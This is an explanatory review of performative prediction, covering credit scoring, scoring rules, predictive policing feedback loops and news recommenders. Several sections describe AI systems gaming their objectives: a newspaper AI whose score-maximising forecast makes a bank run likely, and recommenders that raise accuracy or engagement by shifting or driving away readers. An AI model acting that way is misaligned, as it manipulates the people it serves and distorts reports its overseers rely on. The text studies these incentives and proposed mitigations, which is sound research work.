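A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times the size of that change, which shifts the gradient by at most εβ times the size of that change. If the loss has curvature at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ times the size of the change in the model. When ε < γ/β, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, so retraining converges to a single stable point.

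Each of the conditions is necessary for this guarantee. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is a straight line in θ rather than a bowl, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. The only stable point is 0, but retraining from anywhere else alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also oscillate if the loss is a bowl with a sharp corner. If the loss is (y − θ)², for which β = γ, and the outcome is 1 + εθ, the guarantee requires ε to be below 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and continues towards 2. With ε = 1, there is no stable point. With ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 moves away from it through 1, 3, 7 and 15.

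A forecaster with little influence on the outcome also has little to gain from exaggerating. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the data.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring task. They took 18,357 people from a public dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression with weights θ on ten features. Simulated applicants could alter three of these features to look safer: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. An applicant with features x moved the three to x − εθ, so a larger ε means the features are easier to change. The changes did not affect whether the applicant defaulted.

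Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a version with only two features, which allowed the whole risk surface to be plotted, the model settled close to the optimum when ε was small and swung back and forth when it was large. The theorem was conservative, since retraining converged for some values of ε above its limit, γ/β. That limit was at most about 0.027 here, and of the values tested only ε = 0.01 met it. A slower method that takes one gradient step per deployment also converged for the small values, though none of them met its stricter condition.

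The experiment simulates applicants with a formula, so it can't show how strongly a bank's real customers would react. Unlike in the interest-rate example, the applicants change what the bank measures but not whether they repay. The distribution map covers both cases. This makes the theorem general, but it also means that "distribution shift" can describe anything from a customer closing an unused credit card to a customer going bankrupt.

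### How much a firm can gain by steering

Whether a firm gains much from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

P = sup\_f (1/|U|) · Σ\_u E[dist(z(u), z\_f(u))]

where U is the set of people who deal with the firm, z(u) is person u's current data, and z\_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f. Power is the largest average change that any available action could cause. To estimate it, an investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to achieve.

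They prove that a model trained on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data and P is the firm's power to shift that data. When P is small, the firm can gain little by steering the data instead of just learning from it.

A lender with a lot of power can do better at its applicants' expense. Suppose it accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold, and applicants can pay to raise their scores without becoming any likelier to repay. If the lender were trained on the original scores, it would set the threshold where an applicant is as likely to repay as not. If it anticipates the applicants' reaction, it does best to raise the threshold by exactly as much as they are willing to raise their scores. People who already deserved a loan must then pay to look better than they are, and for some the cost cancels the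 loan's entire benefit.

Competition can remove this power. In a simple model, two lenders offer the same service and applicants always choose the one that treats them better, which leaves neither lender with any such power. In another model, the market approaches a stable point as the number of identical firms grows. If those firms collude, they can choose the optimal point together, as a monopolist would. So the same forecasting method may be harmless when a small bank uses it but harmful when a dominant one does.

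Hardt and colleagues also derive a figure for a real market from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase on the second slot's rate of about 0.023. If one viewer's advertisements don't affect another viewer's clicks, this increase is a lower bound on the search engine's power, because a search engine can do more than swap two advertisements. The bound measures what the firm could do rather than what it does, and Hardt and colleagues caution that inferring harm from power takes further argument.

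### Scores that reward false forecasts

Squared error, also known in another form as the quadratic score, already rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting, so switching to another score designed for honesty may not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Statisticians call such scores strictly proper. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the highest expected score only by saying 70%. The logarithmic score is another example.

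The proof that these rules reward honesty assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that without this assumption strictly proper rules can fail to deter experts from manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with two outcomes and audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the problem more generally. They count a forecast p as honest if p = f(p), where f(p) is what the forecaster believes once p is published. They show that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and some other forecast scores higher. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no honest forecast that gives every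 outcome a nonzero probability is optimal.

In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn 0.82 on average, because the score depends on how predictable the outcome is, not on whether the bank survives. If the forecaster instead announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6% and the expected score is 0.892, the highest available. A forecaster that cares only about this score would therefore make a bank run likely, even though a forecast of 10% would have been accurate.

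Oesterheld and colleagues also used simulations to see how large the errors get. They generated 1,000 random response functions over five possible outcomes and searched for the forecast with the best expected quadratic score for each. In the 948 runs that finished, this forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities it led to and 0.15 away from the honest forecast, measured as a straight-line distance between lists of five probabilities. Large distortions can therefore occur without a carefully chosen counterexample, but the response functions were linear and random, so these numbers don't estimate the errors of any real forecaster.

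With two outcomes, a special rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small, but only if the stakes grow exponentially across the range of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that the rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same kind of imbalance. A model trained on such a score may learn very little about the part of the range where the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, when several forecasts would be honest, the special rule favours either the one with the highest probability of a run or the one with the lowest.

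Changing how the forecaster learns works better. If training adjusts the forecast while holding the outcome probabilities fixed, then updates the probabilities and repeats, it settles only on honest forecasts. In the bank example, any starting forecast below 60% leads to a final forecast of 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. The training neither favours a run nor protects the bank from one, and the final forecast is perfectly accurate in both cases.

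### Forecasts conditional on the response

In some situations, no forecast can be correct once people respond to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example about Covid-19. A forecaster announces the probability of many cases. If it is above ½, policymakers impose social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, they do nothing and there are many. No forecast therefore matches the outcome it produces. The 1954 argument fails here because the policy response changes abruptly at ½. A forecaster who retrained after every wave would alternate between 0 and 1.

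Boeken and colleagues suggest making two forecasts instead of one: the probability of many cases with distancing, and the probability without it. In the example, the correct answers are 0 and 1. They stay correct whatever policymakers do with them, and policymakers who read them will choose distancing. The target is now what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariant:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

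Here Y is the outcome, A is the response, and do(F) means issuing the forecast F. Once the response is known, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

They prove that, if we know only the causal diagram, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the response separates the forecast from the outcome in that diagram. The condition fails if the forecast also affects the outcome by a route that the response leaves out. For example, if frightened people read the forecast and stay at home before any official decision, the forecast affects the number of cases directly, and conditioning on policy doesn't remove the effect. The forecaster would also have to condition on people's own precautions.

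A hidden common cause can also break the separation. Suppose policymakers impose distancing when either the public forecast or a confidential hospital report looks alarming. If they impose it after a mild forecast, the hospital report must have been alarming, so a high case count is more likely than if they had imposed it after an alarming forecast. The probability of a high case count given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects case numbers only through policy.

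The bank at the start of this section passes only part of the test. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that predicting default at a given interest rate could solve the problem of rates that cause defaults. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their payment habits to suit the model, because this undermines the correlations the model learned from older data. The bank run does worse still. Depositors respond to the forecast by withdrawing their money, and a run consists of mass withdrawals, so a forecast of a run given mass withdrawals would be accurate but useless.

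Even when conditioning makes the target independent of the forecast, an ordinary score can still reward a dishonest forecast. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from research on decision markets, which we can picture as a choice between two projects. One has a 50% chance of success and the other has 25%. A manager will run whichever project has the higher forecast, and only that forecast is scored.

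| Forecast for the first project | Forecast for the second project | Project the manager runs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | first | −0.25 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | second | −0.19 |

The forecaster scores better by understating the first project's chance of success, because a project that usually fails is easier to predict than one that could go either way. Its forecast for the second project is accurate, but its false forecast for the first will never be tested because nobody will run that project. Conditioning on the response stops the forecaster from improving its score by changing a project's outcome, but the forecaster can still influence which of its forecasts are tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary proper scoring rule reliably rewards correct forecasts if the score depends only on the outcome and the forecast for the response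 that happens, and if nothing restricts how forecasts influence responses.

The first of their two solutions is to pay the forecaster according to how well the manager's decision turns out, plus an accuracy bonus too small to ever make a worse decision more profitable for the forecaster. This works if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast and the values of any two options differ by at least a known amount. It makes steering harmless by giving the forecaster the manager's goals, so it is only as good as those goals.

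The other way is to score only the forecaster's mistake, which is the first term in (p − f)² + p(1 − p). All the reward for steering comes from the second term. Without that term, the best model for the coin is the stable one at 0.25, and the newspaper's AI has no reason to prefer a bank run to a quiet week, or the reverse. Nobody knows p, but an evaluator can estimate the forecaster's mistake without bias from repeated outcomes if at least two of them follow each response that occurs. A lender that makes the same forecast for many similar borrowers could do this, but a forecaster of a single pandemic couldn't.

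Boeken and colleagues also mention Rubi Hudson's proposal to have several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, and an older method that gives more weight to outcomes that follow rare responses. That method requires the decision-maker to take every option some of the time, which in the example means occasionally running the project that looks worse. One group of researchers took a simpler approach with Covid, forecasting only a short way ahead so that new policies would have little time to affect the outcome.

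### Measuring the reaction in practice

Kehrenberg and colleagues classify problems by how much the developer knows about the distribution map, which describes how the data change as people react to a deployed model. This knowledge largely determines which methods are available. A developer who can simulate the reaction can retrain as often as necessary before deploying anything. Checking whether a model is stable is fairly easy because it requires only data from that model's own deployment. To check whether it is optimal, the developer must compare it with every other model after each one's deployment, and small experiments can miss the best model even when the reaction is smooth.

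The results are also easy to misread. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review 84 works and conclude that practitioners lack a straightforward way to judge how strong these effects are in a given case. They propose a matrix that compares the strength of a model's influence with the severity of its effects, and illustrate the problem with two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them. If the follow-up works, the patients stay well and the predictions appear wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient's death makes the prediction appear correct.

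The second model would score better than the first on a test of accuracy. Forecasts conditional on treatment should help, because doctors need to know a patient's chances with and without treatment. Boeken and colleagues show that with such a target, a single round of retraining can produce a model that is correct, stable and optimal for a score that counts only the forecaster's mistakes. But their proof requires that every response remain possible after every forecast. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, the hospital will have no records of how such patients do with treatment, and retraining cannot supply them.

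## Police patrols sent where earlier patrols found crime

Police forecasts can leave the same kind of gap in the data as the hospital's missing treatment records, even if the forecasts have no effect on crime. Officers come across crimes only where they are patrolling. If those crimes determine where the next patrol goes, the forecast influences which crimes enter its own data.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop mathematically. Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The paper's main example is PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities used. It adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate in the same area. PredPol only fits the records that the police give it, and gets no reward for increasing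 recorded crime.

### An urn with two districts

Picture a city with one officer, two districts and an urn of balls marked A or B. Each day has three steps:

1. Someone draws a ball and sends the officer to the district marked on it.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. The ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, an extra ball with the same letter goes in too.

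The share of A balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues count the result as correct if each district's share of patrols matches its share of crime. They generously assume that patrols find crime at the true rate and don't change that rate.

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in both districts, but the urn starts with six A balls and four B balls because the police used to patrol A more. On the first day, the chance of adding an A ball is 0.6 × 10% = 6%, and the chance of adding a B ball is 4%. New balls tend to arrive in the same 6:4 ratio as the old ones, so nothing corrects the urn towards 5:5. The long-run share of patrols that go to A is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, the starting numbers of balls. It averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.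 If the urn started with 600 and 400 balls, the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points, so the old imbalance would almost certainly persist. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day would eventually learn that the two rates are equal.

Now suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. From an evenly filled urn, 52.4% of new balls are marked B, which is B's correct share. But once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, the officer goes there more often, and 54.8% of new balls are marked B. The odds that a new ball is marked B are always 1.1 times the odds in the urn. The mix can settle only when new balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, which requires the urn to be all A or all B. Ensign and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the share of balls for the district with more crime approaches 100%, so a difference of one percentage point eventually sends almost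 every patrol to B.

If the urn starts with five balls of each kind, it would typically take billions of recorded crimes for B's balls to make up 90% of the urn. A wider gap between the crime rates speeds this up, and so does deleting old records, as PredPol does.

In both cases, the distortion comes entirely from treating a record of where officers looked as a record of where crime happened. Neither case involves an incentive. The urn model involves no score to raise and no comparison between ways of assigning patrols. An agent rewarded for recording crime, however, might learn to exploit the selection.

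### Adding crimes that residents report

Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered crimes, which officers come across, from reported crimes, which residents tell the police about. Reports can come from both districts wherever the officer is. If λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, and w_d and w_r are the weights given to discovered and reported crimes, with w_d + w_r = 1, then A's share of the urn, x, settles where

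x = (w_d·λ_A·x + w_r·λ_A) / (w_d·[λ_A·x + λ_B·(1 − x)] + w_r·[λ_A + λ_B])

The top line is the average number of A balls added each day and the bottom line is the average number of all balls added. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to the true rates. The reports then keep the urn from emptying of either kind of ball, but they don't remove the error:

| Crime rates in A and B | Records used | Correct share of patrols for A | Long-run share for A |
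|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | discovered only | 50% | random, depending on the starting balls |
| 10% and 11% | discovered only | 47.6% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | both, weighted equally | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 10% and 30% | both, weighted equally | 25% | 17.7% |

The error is small when the districts are similar or when discovered crimes have little weight. Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast is also least useful when districts are similar, since police buy one to find out which districts need more officers.

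### Discounting what frequent patrols find

Under their correction, a second ball is drawn whenever the officer finds a crime, and the crime goes into the data only if that ball names the other district. The more often the officer visits a district, the larger the share of its discovered crimes that is left out of the data.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, finding about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the urn is 90% A, the second draw keeps 10% of the crimes from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves about nine from each. In general, if x is the share of A balls in the urn and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the chance of adding an A ball is x·λ_A·(1 − x), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − x)·λ_B·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls are added in the ratio λ_A : λ_B however the officer's time is divided.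 Crimes reported by residents don't need this correction, because the reports don't depend on where the officer went.

Discarding 82 of 100 records wastes data, so a standard method from survey statistics, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, keeps them all and divides each by the probability of the visit that produced it. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Both methods work because the department knows how likely it was to send an officer to each district. Neither works for a district that officers never visit.

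### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues built on a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?*, which tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data by combining a synthetic population, built to match the city's demographics, with answers to a 2011 national health survey.

Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the 2010 police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. This part of the study included no feedback, so the algorithm was reproducing a pattern that years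 of human decisions had already put into the records.

To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20% and included the extra crimes in the algorithm's data on later days. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere. Because Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure, the experiment shows what happens if officers find more crime where the software sends them, but doesn't measure how much more they find.

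Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test the urn and the correction. They compared the region with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen region that had seven. The regions' estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first region should have received 61.0% of patrols. In a simulation that removed 1% of the balls each day, the urn sent every patrol to the first region when it was updated only with discovered crimes. With reports weighted equally, the formula above gives that region a share of about 66%. With the correction, its simulated share settled near 61%.

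They then filtered the records fed into PredPol without changing the program. They simulated one year 300 times. With unfiltered records, the results varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the correct shares. With filtered records, the results were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

### Whether deployed systems worked this way

PredPol's defenders object that it was never meant to use this kind of data. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) write that most place-based systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, rather than arrests. The team, which includes founders of PredPol, analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes without knowing whether the algorithm or a human analyst had drawn it. The racial mix of arrests did not differ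 significantly between the two kinds of map. There were about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but arrests per crime were similar or lower.

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It is weak evidence about feedback, because it compared days randomly assigned to one kind of map or the other and didn't follow what happens when patrols shape the data for years. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

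Some police departments did use PredPol's software to predict drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American jurisdictions. PredPol said it told clients to leave out drug offences and others that depend on officers' discretion, but its software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related crime for Piscataway, New Jersey. The Markup also found reasons to doubt that the feedback loop was always complete, since predictions can influence which crimes are recorded only if officers follow them. Arrests did not correlate strongly with predictions, and incomplete records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of them.

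If a system uses mostly reports, the urn model predicts little feedback. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 6% of reported crimes come from police on the scene. With that proportion of discovered crimes in the urn, the district with a 10% crime rate would get 47.5% of patrols instead of 47.6%.

That calculation still assumes that residents report crime equally everywhere. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) dropped this assumption in a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on victims' reports alone. In Usaquén, where victims report 13% of crimes, the model predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where they report 28%, it predicted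 126.1%. When the researchers divided the predictions by each district's reporting rate, the numbers of hot spots came closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong blocks because the surveys don't measure reporting block by block.

This selection comes from residents rather than from the forecast, and it is harder to correct because a department can look up where it sent its officers but not who decided not to call. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) therefore flags areas whose reporting profile differs from that of similar areas, without estimating how much crime is missing from the records.

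Lum replies to the objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, saying that reports and arrests are both likely to be biased. Lum also points out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative data would become unrepresentative if officers found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

The effect of patrols on recorded crime seems to depend on the type of crime. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the list of crimes it gave PredPol in November 2019. The software kept calculating boxes, the areas it flags for patrol, from the old list without sending them to officers, which provided a comparison group. Police presence reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes, and there was suggestive evidence that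 it increased recorded traffic incidents. Patrols can therefore lower the next forecast by deterring burglaries, so that fewer occur, but they also record traffic offences that would otherwise be missed, which would raise it.

A more realistic simulation also complicates the urn model's prediction that patrols will steadily concentrate in one district. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of crime in Baltimore under eight combinations of officer numbers, reporting and crime types. They compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crime has been densest. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios and was usually the fairest by race. But inequality in patrols between neighbourhoods grew in all eight scenarios under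 PredPol, compared with six under a map based on the past month and three under a map based on a longer history.

PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but usually towards white neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so they could not measure any bias already in those records. Their results suggest that replacing PredPol with an older method of mapping crime wouldn't remove the feedback.

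Many cities have given up on the software, often because it didn't seem useful. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its police inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. By mid-2026, stand-alone products had largely disappeared. PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica, and SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) had taken over its clients and made prediction one feature of a larger package.

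## A news recommender whose readers change with what it shows

A news site's recommender has a score to raise, such as how accurately it predicts what readers will click, whereas PredPol gained nothing by recording more crime. Like the bank that forecasts defaults, the recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making people more predictable, for instance by driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

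Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's data caused by its own outputs. It overlaps with performative prediction and covers changes in who visits the site as well as in what each visitor wants. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions prevents the crashes it predicts. But a news site's operators want good predictions about the readers they already have, and good predictions about readers whom the site has made easier to predict raise the score just as much.

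Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which training methods reveal the incentive to cause such shifts. The tests are so simple that any learner able to pick up the incentive should act on it. The researchers then tried the same methods on a simulated news site.

### Two tests for a hidden incentive

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But one of the guesses also affects the other number. If that guess is above 0.5, the other number is certain to be 0 at the next step.

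The number behind the switch has a variance of 1. Suppose the other number does too. A learner that always guesses 0 for both then has an average total loss of 2 per step. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the number behind the switch has an average loss of about 1.25 on it (the extra 0.25 is 0.5²) and none on the other. The deliberately bad guess therefore reduces the total loss by more than a third.

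Ordinary training doesn't find this. Each update compares the latest guesses with the latest numbers, which pulls the guess for the switch towards 0. The benefit of a high guess comes one step later, and the update doesn't credit the earlier guess for it.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent plays against its own previous move:

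| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating now, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues made the agent myopic (γ = 0), so it should defect.

In this test, cooperation counts as failure because it stands for any behaviour that gives up some reward now to make the environment more profitable later, such as showing articles that will drive away unpredictable readers. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never failed either test.

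### What an outer loop adds

Engineers often run a second training process around the first. One such method, population-based training, trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Engineers usually use it to find good settings, but it also copies everything the learners have learned, so it selects among their behaviours too.

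Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop without changing the score or the myopic training inside it. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common when the outer loop copied learners more often, which gave it more chances to select. They were also more common in larger populations, because these were more likely to include a few learners that happened to sacrifice present reward for future reward.

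One explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon. By the time it compares scores, an agent that has been cooperating for several steps is getting 0, while one that has been defecting is getting −½. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the sum of the last T rewards. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

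But population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The other proposed cause is a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better state, and a method that compares rewards can wrongly attribute the higher reward to the current action.

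In an example adapted from the paper, five agents all cooperate and get 0. One switches to defection and gets ½ because its previous move was to cooperate, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. The copy also gets ½ on its first move, but by then the original is getting −½. Soon both defectors are getting −½, which is less than the cooperators get, so the outer loop replaces them with cooperators and defection doesn't spread.

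The same correlation can mislead a single agent with no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −½, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly repeats whichever action has the higher estimate, with some random exploration. Most of its cooperation therefore follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −½. The two estimates can stay close indefinitely, because whenever the estimate for defection is higher, the agent defects several times in a row and the poor rewards bring that estimate back down.

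In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot in their main text, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. It failed in 10 of the full set of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The failures depended on a contrived start, in which the agent was given a synthetic memory of defecting after a defection and then began as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary systems would fail.

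Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which learners rotate among copies of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the sacrifice no longer improves the first learner's relative score. In both tests, swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of only 10 agents with copying at every step, in which cooperation still reached as much as 20%.

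### The simulated news site

The news site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each step goes as follows:

1. A reader arrives. Types with more loyalty to the site arrive more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the reader's type and predicts which type of article the reader will click. It draws the top article at random according to those predictions.
3. The reader clicks an article according to their interests.
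4. That type of reader becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes the top article, and also becomes more interested in articles of that type.

The last step combines two effects. People tend to leave a site that doesn't suit them, and psychologists have found that seeing a false story once makes it seem more accurate. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing the story also makes similar stories more interesting.

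The experiment consisted of 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared ordinary training with a version that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, but so did the drift in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Interests also ended up further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

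Better predictions alone might cause some of this drift, because they put articles that readers like at the top of the page. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Copying was associated with less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The pattern held in other settings as long as the audience was roughly balanced at the start and its make-up changed faster than its interests.

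The simulation assumes that readers drift, so it can't show that real readers do. Unlike the two small tests, it shows that an outer loop can increase drift when a recommender also has a legitimate way to improve.

Context swapping didn't help here. The 20 copies of the site started with identical readers but diverged, so predictions that suited one copy could be wrong for the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and had no clear effect on drift when there was one. A real site that rotated recommenders among groups of readers might have the same problem, since those groups would also differ.

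### Estimating the shift from logs

If a company can't be sure that its training method hides the incentive, it can try to measure how much the recommender shifts readers' preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose doing this before deployment, using logs of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022).

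Logs contain choices but not preferences, so the method needs an assumption about how the two are related. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, an item as a vector x, and the user's engagement with the item as uₜ·x. The user picks an item from a list of recommendations with probability proportional to e^(β·uₜ·x), adjusted for how common such items are in the list. A larger β makes choices less random.

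They then train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and the training compares the prediction with what the user actually picked. Since the network can predict choices only by way of preferences, it has to learn how preferences change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method repeats four steps:

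1. Estimate the user's current preferences from the history.
2. Let the new recommender produce a list.
3. Simulate a choice from that list.
4. Add the list and the choice to the history.

The forecast still needs a standard for which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues treat a few "safe" shifts as baselines and flag large departures from them. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, and another is the preferences the user would develop with a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender. These baselines don't settle which of a person's changing preferences should count, and the method may penalise some harmless changes.

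If vₜ is the user's preferences under a safe shift and xₜ is what the user chose under the new recommender, the distance from the safe shift is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

A large distance means the user now likes things they would otherwise have cared less about. The penalised recommender maximises a weighted sum of engagement under the user's current preferences, initial preferences, and random-feed preferences.

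Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. Preferences were directions on a circle, and users started near 130°. Their choices were least random near 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions. Users also tended to adopt preferences that were easy to satisfy with what they expected to see. A recommender trained with a long horizon moved almost all users' preferences to one part of the circle, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser extent.

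| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users got nothing of value from what they chose, judged by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company that depends on engagement might consider it large.

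These results come from training and evaluation on the true simulated users. In practice, a company would have only the learned model, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders inside it. The true total was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which ranked the two correctly but more than doubled the score of the unpenalized recommender, the one that changed its users most. A company that set a minimum acceptable score instead of comparing recommenders could therefore approve a manipulative one.

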